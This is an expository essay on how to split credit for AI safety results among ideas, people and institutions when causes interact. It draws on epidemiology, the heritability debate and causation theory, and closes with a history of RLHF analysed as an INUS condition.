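# Dividing credit for AI safety's influence among ideas, people and institutions when their effects interact

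## What it means to split credit among ideas, people and institutions

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its members write papers and books, train researchers, found organisations and lobby companies and governments. This work sometimes leads to a result, such as a new way of training models or a new law, and funders and historians want to know what caused the result. The possible causes mostly fall into three groups, or *channels*: ideas, people and institutions. Philosophers, lawyers and epidemiologists (who study the causes of disease in populations) have worked on similar problems for much longer, and most of the tools for dividing credit come from them.

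In an invented case, someone publishes a method for finding flaws in AI models that ordinary testing misses. A researcher, Nadia, works out how to run it on large models. A laboratory lets her try it on its own systems and then makes the check a standing rule. In the first year, the check and a few outside reports catch 64 serious flaws. If the method, Nadia and the laboratory had all been absent, outsiders would still have reported 4. The question is how to divide credit for the other 60 among the three.

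Splitting the credit into equal thirds sounds fair, and so does giving most of it to Nadia, who did the work. Whether either split has a basis in the facts depends on what would have happened in situations that never arose, so it helps to write those situations down.

### The value table

A *value table* lists the outcome for every combination of causes present or absent. The *outcome* here is the number of flaws caught in the year, and v(S) is the outcome when only the causes in the set S are present. With three causes, the table has eight entries. Here are two ways to fill them in.

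| Causes present | Working separately | Working only together |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| idea | 14 | 4 |
| Nadia | 24 | 4 |
| laboratory | 34 | 4 |
| idea and Nadia | 34 | 4 |
| idea and laboratory | 44 | 4 |
| Nadia and laboratory | 54 | 4 |
| all three | 64 | 64 |

The right-hand column fits the story above, in which the method is useless without someone who can run it and Nadia can do nothing without access to the models. The left-hand column fits a different story, in which volunteers elsewhere use the published method to find 10 flaws, Nadia finds 20 with older techniques of her own, the laboratory's existing testers find 30, and no two of them find the same flaw. The top and bottom rows are the same in both columns, so someone who knew only what happened, and what would have happened with none of the three, could not tell which story was true.

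The *but-for effect* of a cause, also called its counterfactual impact, is the actual outcome minus what the outcome would have been without that cause. Courts use a yes-or-no version. The Ninth Circuit's *Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a model jury instruction for American job discrimination cases, tells jurors to "change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure is a but-for cause, and neither has to be the only cause or even the main one.

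Nadia's but-for effect is 64 − 44 = 20 in the left-hand column and 64 − 4 = 60 in the right-hand column, where the idea and the laboratory also have but-for effects of 60 each.

The *joint effect* is the but-for effect of removing several causes together. In both columns, removing all three causes reduces the total by 60 flaws. The separate effects also add up to 60 in the left column (10 + 20 + 30), but in the right column they add up to 180, three times the joint effect.

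### Effects that add up and effects that interact

Causes are *additive* when their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects, whichever other causes are present. In the left-hand column, Nadia adds 20 flaws whether she works alone, with either of the others or with both. Her share is therefore a third, the idea's is a sixth and the laboratory's is a half. This is a *well-defined division* because it follows from the value table with no further choice of rule.

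The right-hand column has no such division. One possible answer is equal thirds, which the Shapley value gives by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. But someone has to choose that rule, and a different reasonable rule, or a different way of grouping the causes, can give other shares. A division that depends on such choices is a *conventional division*. The biologist Richard Lewontin made much the same distinction using the example of two men building a wall.

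The left-hand story is somewhat contrived. An idea does nothing until somebody uses it, so the story had to include outside volunteers for the idea to have an effect of its own. This is a reason to expect the effects of the three channels to interact more often than they add up.

*Interaction* is the part of a joint effect left over after subtracting the separate effects, each measured from a starting point where neither cause is present. For two causes A and B it is

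v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) applies this formula to lung cancer data. The risk was 0.0011 for people with neither exposure, 0.0095 for people who only smoked, 0.0067 for people exposed only to asbestos and 0.0450 for people with both exposures. The interaction is 0.0299, about two thirds of the risk for people with both.

The same quantity also measures how far but-for effects overshoot. Add the but-for effects of A and B, subtract their joint effect, and the formula above comes back:

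[v(AB) − v(B)] + [v(AB) − v(A)] − [v(AB) − v(neither)] = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) works through a case with rounder numbers. Among 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, 35 get lung cancer. With smoking alone the number would be 10, with asbestos alone 5 and with neither 1. Removing smoking prevents 30 cases and removing asbestos prevents 25. These add up to 55, but removing both prevents only 34. The surplus of 21 is the interaction. Those 21 people needed both exposures to fall ill, so the sum counts them twice.

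The arithmetic doesn't show which of the two causes the 21 cases belong to. As *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains, B's presence always changes A's effect by the same amount as A's presence changes B's.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which government scientists attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancer, leaving far less than 40% for work. The 40% may well have been too high, but the rebuttal fails because one case of cancer can have several causes and count in full towards each, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%. Similarly, if a report adds up the but-for effects of many AI safety projects, the total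 can exceed their combined effect even if every figure is correct.

With three causes, measuring the interaction between two can also mislead, because it may depend on whether the third is present. In the right-hand column, the interaction between any two channels is 4 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 0 when the third is missing and 60 when it is present. A study of ideas and people at places with no willing laboratory would therefore find that neither had any effect, alone or together.

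Whether effects interact also depends on the scale used to measure them. *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives an example in which the risk is 0.02 with neither factor, 0.05 with one, 0.07 with the other, and 0.10 with both. Separately, the factors add 0.03 and 0.05 to the risk, and together they add 0.08, so they do not interact on the difference scale. On the ratio scale, they multiply the risk by 2.5 and 3.5 separately but by only 5 together, less than the 8.75 expected without interaction. If both factors have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Differences are the sensible choice for dividing credit, because the credit is for a number of flaws, votes or lives.

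Interaction can also be negative, when causes can substitute for one another. In *overdetermination*, more causes are at work than the outcome needed, so removing any one changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of two huntsmen who shoot the same person at the same moment. In *causal preemption*, one cause produces the outcome and cuts off a backup that would have produced it. The Encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes an assassin who fires while a partner, seeing this, holds back. In American law, "preemption" has an unrelated meaning, the doctrine that federal law supersedes conflicting state law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains.

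Positive and negative interactions can cancel out in an average. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill from either of two exposures and one who falls ill only from both together. Each exposure alone makes one of the two ill, and the exposures together make both ill, so the effects look additive on average, although they are additive for neither person. The same could happen with two laboratories, so a table of averages over many cases is weak evidence about any one case.

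### Without what, exactly?

Every entry in a value table except the one that actually happened describes an imagined situation, and a phrase like "without Nadia" leaves most of that situation unspecified. According to *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, a claim of this kind must specify a target, at least two alternative actions (doing nothing counts as one) and an outcome measured at or over a stated time. Its example compares Yugoslavia's revocation of Kosovo's autonomy with a history in which the revocation never occurred, using the death rate of residents during 1999 as the outcome.

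The choice of contrast can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Go back to the right-hand column:

- "Without Nadia" may mean an empty post. Then the year's total falls to 4 and her but-for effect is 60. If the laboratory would have hired its next-best candidate, who would have brought the total to 50, Nadia's but-for effect is 14.
- "Without the idea" may mean that nobody ever has it, which again costs 60 flaws. If another group would have published the same method halfway through the year, and the work had then gone at the same pace, the loss is 30.
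- The idea may also be known but ignored. That costs 60, but what is missing now is somebody's decision to use the method, and the loss says as much about people or the laboratory as about the idea.

Each of these readings is a valid answer to a different question. But comparing a person's credit with an idea's is misleading if the person's is measured against an empty post and the idea's against a six-month delay.

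Some epidemiologists think a contrast must be specified very precisely. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who argue that the effect of obesity is ill defined until someone says how the weight would be lost, since exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. The paper objects that on this view neither obesity nor high blood pressure could count as a cause at all, and that epidemiology has done well by studying such things. That is a strong defence of looking for causes, but Hernán and Taubman's worry is hard to avoid when dividing credit, because a share is a number that changes with the contrast. The problem is worst for institutions. A laboratory might be absent because it never existed, because it refused to cooperate or because a rival took its place, and each absence would leave Nadia in a different position.

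One convention narrows the options by holding the past fixed until just before the change. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory is the starting point for the encyclopedia's entry on counterfactuals, normally followed it. Removing Nadia then means keeping whatever led the laboratory to advertise her job and tracing what happens afterwards, including whom the laboratory hires instead.

Credit also depends on how we treat timing. Rothman and Greenland count something as a cause of a disease event even if the event would merely have happened later without it. By that standard, a researcher who brings a discovery forward by a month is one of its causes. People don't always regard something that changes an event's timing as a cause of the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. People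 say that the rain caused the delay but deny that it caused the fire. The practical remedy is to include a date in the outcome. "The laboratory had the check in place by March" and "the laboratory ever adopted the check" are separate outcomes, and an idea that somebody else was about to publish may matter a great deal for the first and hardly at all for the second.

### When one event belongs to two channels

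Suppose that Nadia also wrote the paper describing the method, so that the paper is both an idea and her work. Removing her from the start removes the paper, so the row "idea without Nadia" no longer describes anything clear. Lewis's theory requires a cause and its effect to be distinct, meaning that they are not the same event, neither is part of the other and neither implies the other. For example, you could not have written "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause you to write "Larry". To receive separate shares of credit, the causes themselves must also be distinct from one another, or one piece of work is credited twice.

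Lawyers meet a milder form of the problem, because one act has many true descriptions. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of Smith, whose act can be described as driving at sixty miles an hour in a built-up area or as driving a Mercedes. Perhaps only the speeding matters to a claim for negligence. Similarly, both rows of the value table can make sense if "the idea" means that the method was available in print, and "Nadia" means what she did after publication, such as getting it to run on large models. But someone has to choose where to draw that line, and drawing it elsewhere moves credit between the channels without changing any facts about the year. Laboratories raise the same difficulty, since every decision a laboratory makes is also a decision by some of the people in it.

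### Three reasons for asking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three uses for the idea of cause: predicting what will follow from given conditions, explaining what has happened, and determining how far agents are responsible for it. People ask about credit in AI safety for roughly the same reasons. They want to decide what to fund next, explain the past or reward somebody.

When people explain an event, they tend to pick out whichever cause was unusual. Fenton-Glynn, in *Causation*, recounts how the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained why people blame a fire on a dropped cigarette and ignore the oxygen, though the fire needed both. In a factory that takes special care to keep oxygen out, people would blame the oxygen. Similarly, two histories with the same value table can lead a historian to credit different causes. If Nadia's method had sat in a journal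 for ten years, and the laboratory had been willing all that time, a historian would say that her arrival made the difference. If she and the laboratory had both been waiting for a method, the historian would credit the idea.

Lewis called such choices "invidious discrimination" and had nothing to say about them. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward argues that they follow regular patterns and often serve a purpose, such as identifying the best place to intervene. He describes experiments in which people read about a staff member and a professor who both take pens from a secretary's desk, leaving the secretary unable to write down an important message. Only staff were allowed to take the pens, and people rate the professor's action as the stronger cause, although both actions were needed to cause the problem. So a history that singles out one person may be a reasonable explanation,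 but it is poor evidence that the person contributed more than the other necessary causes did.

Rewards also depend on considerations that no value table contains, such as effort, risk and promises. In law, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for it. For example, an employer may have to pay for what an employee did. Modern law also holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible, and prizes likewise go only to people and organizations. Nobody can pay an idea, so its share goes to an author or an employer, which leaves only people and institutions as channels for reward.

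Funders need to estimate the effect of adding something to what is already in place. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that the strength of a cause depends on how common its causal partners are. In an example from *A Tutorial on Interaction*, 100 doses of a drug would cure six extra patients in a group with one genotype and three in a group without it, so the doses should go to the first group. For a funder choosing among AI safety projects, the equivalent of the genotype is whatever a project needs and cannot supply for itself. With a salary, someone like Nadia can find 60 flaws a year if a method has been published and a laboratory is willing to give her access, but she can find none if every laboratory refuses.

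## Genes and environment: an older dispute over dividing joint causes

Geneticists met the same problem when they asked how much of a trait such as height comes from genes and how much from the environment. The question became a public dispute after 1969, when the psychologist Arthur Jensen inferred from statistics on IQ that intelligence depends mostly on genes. Lewontin (2006) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, that such statistics can't answer the question because they measure something else.

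The paper starts with the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, their contributions add together, so each man's share is well defined and can be fairly measured by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, their contributions interact, since neither mortar nor bricks can make the wall alone. Lewontin thought it absurd to compare these contributions by measuring volumes of mortar and brick, and even more absurd to attribute some number of inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

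Both sides largely agree that nobody can divide a body weight of 70 kilograms into 50 from genes and 20 from the environment. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, accepts this while defending the statistics that Lewontin attacked.

### What analysis of variance measures

Geneticists responded by asking how much of the *variation* in height across a population is associated with differences in genes, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. The variance of a trait is the average squared distance from the mean. Geneticists usually use the *analysis of variance* to split it into a portion for the average differences between genotypes (genetic make-ups), a portion for the average differences between environments, and a remainder for interaction. *Heritability* is the genetic portion as a fraction of the total variance.

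In *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, Lu and Bourrat (2022) analyze two invented plant populations. Each has two genotypes and three environments, with equal numbers of plants in every combination. The entries are plant heights.

| Population and genotype | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, genotype 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
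| Additive, genotype 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Interacting, genotype 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Interacting, genotype 2 | 27 | 20 | 13 | 20 |

In the additive population, the total variance is 41.7. Genotypes account for 25 and environments for 16.7, so heritability is 60%. In the interacting population, the total is 49.7. Genotypes again account for 25, but environments account for only 0.7 and interaction for 24. Environments still have large effects on height in this population, even though they explain little more than 1% of the variance. Moving from environment 1 to environment 3 makes one genotype 10 units taller and the other 14 units shorter, but the two changes nearly cancel in the average.

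Each row of the table is a *norm of reaction*, which gives the trait's value for one genotype in each environment. A set of these norms is a value table in which the causes can have more than two settings. Lewontin argued that geneticists should study norms of reaction because they show how changing a given organism's environment would affect it. When the effects are additive, the norms plot as parallel lines, and he accepted that analysis of variance then describes the causes correctly.

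Real norms of reaction are often far from parallel. When Lewontin plotted the survival of fruit fly larvae of many genotypes at three temperatures, many of the lines crossed. Few such plots exist for people, because nobody can raise the same genotype repeatedly in different environments. Anyone studying the history of AI safety has a similar problem, because nobody can rerun a year with one organisation missing.

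The paper's central objection is that analysis of variance is *local*, meaning that its result depends on which genotypes and environments a population contains, and in what proportions. The genetic portion may be small because genes have little influence on the trait, or because they have a great deal of influence but everyone carries the same ones, and the analysis can't distinguish these two cases.

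The point predates 1974. Lu and Bourrat recount that in the 1930s the biologist Lancelot Hogben put to R. A. Fisher, who had introduced analysis of variance, the problem of norms of reaction that aren't parallel. Fisher eventually replied that the method "only considers additive effects".

### One mechanism, opposite shares

A small calculation shows how far the shares can move. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when two causes, G and E, are both present. G is present in 90% of cases and E, independently, in 10%, so the outcome occurs in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases. If we score the outcome as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't, its mean is 0.09 and its variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819.

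- **G's portion.** The outcome averages 0.10 in cases with G and 0 in cases without it. These averages lie 0.01 above the mean and 0.09 below it, so the portion is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.0009.
- **E's portion.** The outcome averages 0.90 in cases with E and 0 in cases without it. These lie 0.81 above the mean and 0.09 below it, so the portion is 0.1 × 0.81² + 0.9 × 0.09² = 0.0729.
- **Interaction.** The rest of the variance is 0.0819 − 0.0009 − 0.0729 = 0.0081.

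The first row below turns these into percentages, and the other rows repeat the sum with other frequencies.

| G present in | E present in | Share for G | Share for E | Share for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The outcome needs both causes in every row, but swapping their frequencies swaps their shares. The rarer cause always gets the larger share, because a cause that is nearly always present can't account for many of the differences between cases. If G were present in every case, its share would be zero.

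The interaction share is misleading too. It is only 10% in the first row, even though neither cause has any effect alone. Lewontin warned that researchers sometimes take a small interaction in one population as proof that the causes are additive, when a narrow range of conditions may have hidden most of the interaction. He also called it a prejudice to treat additivity as the right default because it is simple.

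Now let G be an idea for checking AI models and E the capacity to carry it out, and consider 100 companies. Ninety know the idea, ten have the capacity, and nine have both and adopt the check. A researcher who compares the companies will find that capacity explains nearly all the variation in adoption and the idea about 1%. This correctly describes how the nine adopters differ from the rest, since 81 of the 91 companies that didn't adopt the check knew about it. But the idea is a but-for cause of all nine adoptions, just as capacity is. If the researcher had studied an industry full of capable companies, few of which had heard of the idea, the idea would have seemed to explain nearly all the variation.

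The variance shares could still help a funder see what is scarce. Telling the remaining ten companies about the idea would produce one more adoption, while giving capacity to the remaining ninety would produce 81. That difference matters for the next grant, once the funder knows what each change costs. But the shares are a poor guide to how much credit for the existing nine adoptions should go to whoever had the idea.

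### Northcott's alternative

The philosopher Robert Northcott thinks that variance is the wrong thing to measure in the first place. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, whose title abbreviates "analysis of variance", defines the strength of a cause C with respect to an effect E as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W).

Here C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the comparison level, and W is the set of background conditions, which stay the same in both terms. This is a but-for effect that specifies the comparison level and the background conditions.

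Suppose a farmer grows a mixture of plant breeds with a mixture of fertilisers. Analysis of variance compares the two factors by sums of squared differences, which in Northcott's invented data are 5,400 for fertiliser and 150 for breed. One new mixture of fertilisers would raise the average plant height by 7.5 units and another by 3, while one new mixture of breeds would raise it by 2.5 and another by 5. If the farmer can afford only one change and the choice is between 7.5 and 2.5, fertiliser is the better purchase. If the choice is between 3 and 5, breed is better, even though the analysis of variance still favours fertiliser.

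*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) gives a second example. An old greenhouse and an old strain of plant together yield 4 units. A new greenhouse alone would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain alone would raise it to 8, but the two together would reduce it to 2. The farmer can afford only one improvement and should clearly buy the strain. Analysis of variance gives some weight to the greenhouse but none to the strain, because the old and new strains both average 5 across the two greenhouses.

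Northcott is right that the fourth combination is irrelevant to the farmer's decision. But the example is somewhat unfair to the method, because a full analysis would attribute 80% of the variance to interaction, and a careful reader would take that as a warning.

The alternative formula does not give a single division of credit, because its results depend on what each cause is compared with. Northcott applies it to a corn plant that grew to 145 cm with an expensive seed strain and the best of three fertilisers. There would be no plant if either genes or environment were missing, so compared with their absence, each has a strength of 145 cm, and so do the two together. Compared with the average of the two other fertilisers, the best one added 45 cm. Compared with the average of the two other strains, the expensive one added 7.5 cm.

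So it can make sense to say that one cause contributed more than another to a single plant, provided the speaker says what the comparison is. Lewontin was wrong to think that interacting causes of an individual event could have no separate quantities. But the quantities divide only the plant's advantage over plants with neither the best fertiliser nor the expensive strain, not its full height of 145 cm. Those other plants average 92.5 cm in the same invented data, and the difference of 52.5 cm is exactly 45 + 7.5. An improvement can therefore have a well-defined division even when the whole has none. For example, two campaigns might divide the credit for tightening an existing safety standard, although nobody could divide the credit for the standard's existence.

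One objection to the formula is that nobody can observe what would have happened under C₀. Northcott replies that every controlled experiment relies on estimating this, and that the estimate often needs only two entries of a table, whereas analysis of variance needs them all. The reply works well for crops, which farmers can plant in many similar plots. It is weaker for a single law or company decision, where the outcome under C₀ has to be estimated from argument and loose comparison.

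### The case for variance methods

Most philosophers of biology side with Lewontin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, though a minority, led by Neven Sesardic, defends the method. The dispute has continued since DNA sequencing became cheap. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, writes that researchers still know essentially nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in human behaviour.

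Lewontin concluded that heritability estimates are useless. The sociologist Jeremy Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, accepts Lewontin's main argument but thinks this conclusion goes too far, because an estimate still gives a fact about one population. High estimates from many studies also persuaded reluctant social scientists to take genes seriously.

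Lu and Bourrat explain that, in the simplest case, heritability measures how much the variance would fall if every member of the population had the same genotype. Among the additive plants, it would fall from 41.7 to 16.7, or by 60%, whichever genotype they shared. Among the interacting plants, it would fall by 66% if they all had genotype 1 and by 34% if they all had genotype 2. Their heritability of 50% is the average of these two figures.

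The same reading explains G's 1% when the outcome needs both causes. Removing G everywhere would abolish the outcome, and with it all of the variance. Supplying G everywhere would increase the variance by about 10%, because the outcome would then occur in 10% of cases instead of 9%. Weighting the 100% fall by the 10% of cases without G, and the 10% rise by the 90% with it, gives an average fall of about 1%. The figure has a causal meaning, but few people who heard it would guess that the outcome can't happen without G.

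Egeland answers the charge of locality by arguing that a finding that holds in one population may still be a causal finding about that population. Researchers can test whether it holds elsewhere, and they have found high heritability for general intelligence in several countries. Much of science is local in this way. People know that eating sugar contributes to diabetes without having tested every possible environment. Causal knowledge also doesn't require knowing the mechanism, since doctors know that a third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ without knowing all the steps in between.

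Egeland concludes only that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of the differences in a trait. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to the influence of ideas. If companies that know about an idea adopt a practice more often than otherwise similar companies that don't, this is evidence that the idea made a difference. But the idea's share of the variance isn't necessarily its share of the credit.

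Even the modest conclusion holds only if the causes don't interact too strongly or vary together too closely. Egeland recounts a thought experiment by Christopher Jencks and colleagues about a society that keeps red-haired children out of school. Genes for red hair would predict low test scores there, even though discrimination lowers the scores. Ideas and institutions could easily vary together in a similar way, because organisations take up ideas and then spread them.

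Egeland notes that researchers have replicated few of the reported interactions between genes and environments, and that those tend to be small. This is relevant evidence about human traits, but a small measured interaction is weaker support for additivity than it seems, because G and E had an interaction share of only 10% even though they depended on each other entirely.

### Fractions that add up to more than 100%

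Epidemiologists reached a similar place by another route. Kenneth Rothman's model, which Rothman and Greenland set out, begins with the *sufficient cause*, a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease. Each member of the set is a *component cause*. A head injury damages someone's balance, and years later that person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are components of one sufficient cause, along with such things as the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail. They interact even though they acted years apart. (Component causes resemble the philosopher J. L. Mackie's INUS conditions, and *Etiological Explanations* (2020) refers to a "Mackie-Rothman model".)

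The *attributable fraction* of a cause is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, removing smoking would lower the rate from 12 to 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. Removing alcohol would lower it to 4, so 67% are attributable to drinking. The two fractions add up to 142%, exceeding the total for the same reason that the but-for effects of smoking and asbestos do.

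The total has no upper limit. If every case of a disease needed ten components, the fractions would add up to 1,000%. Shrinking the 75% and 67% in proportion until they add up to 100% gives smoking 53% and alcohol 47%, but this division is a convention, and neither new figure measures how many cases anyone could prevent.

Phenylketonuria shows how this applies to genes. People with this inherited disorder can't properly break down phenylalanine, which is present in most protein, and without treatment it can cause severe intellectual disability. A suitable diet prevents the disability, although many people think of the disorder as purely genetic. Rothman and Greenland argue that such a case is attributable in full to genes and in full to the environment. In a population where everyone eats an ordinary diet, however, only the genes vary, so an analysis of variance would attribute all the variation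 in the disability to genes. Lewontin pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment changes.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate the two kinds of measure with an example about chickens. Some strains develop yellow shanks, or lower legs, if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps many strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees that only one strain develops the trait, and regards it as genetic. A neighbour who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, regards it as a matter of diet. Both farmers are right about their own flocks. On either farm, the attributable fraction for yellow shanks is 100% for the genes and 100% for the corn.

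### Changing the scale

Interaction depends on the scale, as the comparison of differences with ratios showed, and in the head and neck cancer rates a change of scale removes it altogether. Smoking raises the rate from 1 to 4 among people who don't drink and from 3 to 12 among drinkers. The increases are 3 and 9, so on the original scale the interaction is 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6. But smoking multiplies the rate by four in both groups. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction is log 12 − log 4 − log 3 + log 1 = 0.

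The effects of smoking and drinking are then additive, and the increase in the logarithm can be divided into about 56% for smoking (log 4 / log 12) and 44% for drinking. These percentages divide a logarithm rather than the number of cases. Unless there is an independent reason for choosing the scale, such shares are conventional, even though they add up to 100%.

Taking logarithms can also create an interaction. In Lu and Bourrat's example of plants whose genotype and environment have additive effects on height, genotype 2 is three times as tall as genotype 1 in environment 1 but only 1.7 times as tall in environment 3. The difference between their log heights therefore depends on the environment.

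In AI safety, causes multiply each other's effects often enough for the choice of scale to matter. Suppose a training programme doubles the number of people looking for flaws in AI models, and a better method doubles the number of flaws each person finds. A yearly total of 10 flaws becomes 20 with either and 40 with both. If we count doublings, the programme and the method contribute one each, so the split is even and well defined. If we count flaws instead, each adds 10 on its own but together they add 30, so 10 of the added flaws can't be credited to either one alone.

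Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of outcomes. If an outcome occurs only when G and E are both present, three of the four entries in the value table are equal and the fourth is higher. This stays true after any such rescaling, so the interaction stays above zero. Crossing norms of reaction also remain, because no such rescaling can turn a gain into a loss.

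Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, separate causal interaction from statistical interaction, in which a model needs an extra term that multiplies two causes together. By one definition they quote, two risk factors act in synergy if some cases of the disease require both. With two exposures, a person can face four combinations and could be ill or well under each, which makes 16 possible patterns of response. One of these is to fall ill only when both exposures are present, and taking the logarithm of the cancer rate doesn't change how many of the smokers who drank fit that pattern.

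## Training AI on human feedback: a result that needed every channel

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Researchers who worried about the safety of advanced AI did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI later used it to turn its language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Like the cancers that needed both smoking and drinking, this result seems to have needed several causes at once.

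In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward, from a formula that its designers wrote. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare many pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The system then trains to earn a high score from the reward model.

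The predictions use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives two outputs the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a one-point lead for the first output gives 73%.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The basic idea came from academic research. The RLHF Book's 2026 lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, starts its timeline with TAMER, a 2008 system that learned from people's scores of its actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) followed the same approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, which had tried it only on much simpler tasks. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks.

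Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They presented the method partly as a response to the worry that AI systems would pursue goals different from ours. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The systems learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they were tested on, with at most five hours of human time per task. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to backflip.

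*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes what happened inside OpenAI. Christiano had considered using simulated feedback for the 2017 project, but his manager, Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried the method on a language model built from an older kind of neural network, and the results looked too weak to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year, started a larger team in 2018. The team built the software for training language models this way and finished its first project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, replaced him.

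*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first of those products, InstructGPT. OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages and often failed to do what users asked. Leike and Ryan Lowe led a team that hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts and rank the model's own answers. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

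ChatGPT followed in November 2022. According to Manke, John Schulman led the OpenAI team that developed it. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, traces it to WebGPT, a model that Schulman's group had trained to answer questions by browsing the web. ChatGPT kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and training on human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing. It also drew on the techniques behind InstructGPT. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023.

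### Mackie's INUS condition

Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie called this an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome.

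To apply this to RLHF, we need to describe the outcome without mentioning the method. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, and "OpenAI released a chatbot trained with RLHF" would make the method necessary by definition. The outcome we use is that, by the end of 2022, the public could use a language model that followed ordinary instructions well. The candidate causes are the method (an idea), the researchers who adapted it to language models (people), and OpenAI with its models, money and customers (an institution).

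- *Insufficient* means that the cause can't produce the outcome alone. The method was in print from 2017, and for years no language model followed instructions because of it. Christiano and Radford knew the method and lacked a strong enough model. By 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, which still ignored many requests.
- *Necessary* means that the rest of the set isn't enough without this part. Take away the method, and the researchers have a powerful model that they can't teach to be helpful. Without the researchers, the method stays in papers about robots and games, and without OpenAI they have no large model to train.
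- *Unnecessary* describes the whole set. Another company might have reached the same outcome with its own researchers and a different method.
- *Sufficient* also describes the whole set. The three causes were enough together, given a background that included fast computer chips and the transformer, the network design from Google on which these models depend.

Mackie called such a background the *causal field*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), nothing in the field can count as a cause, so a person's birth is a cause of their death only if the speaker hasn't already taken the birth for granted. Which ideas a historian can credit therefore depends on the field they choose, and the transformer is one of them only if they don't take it for granted.

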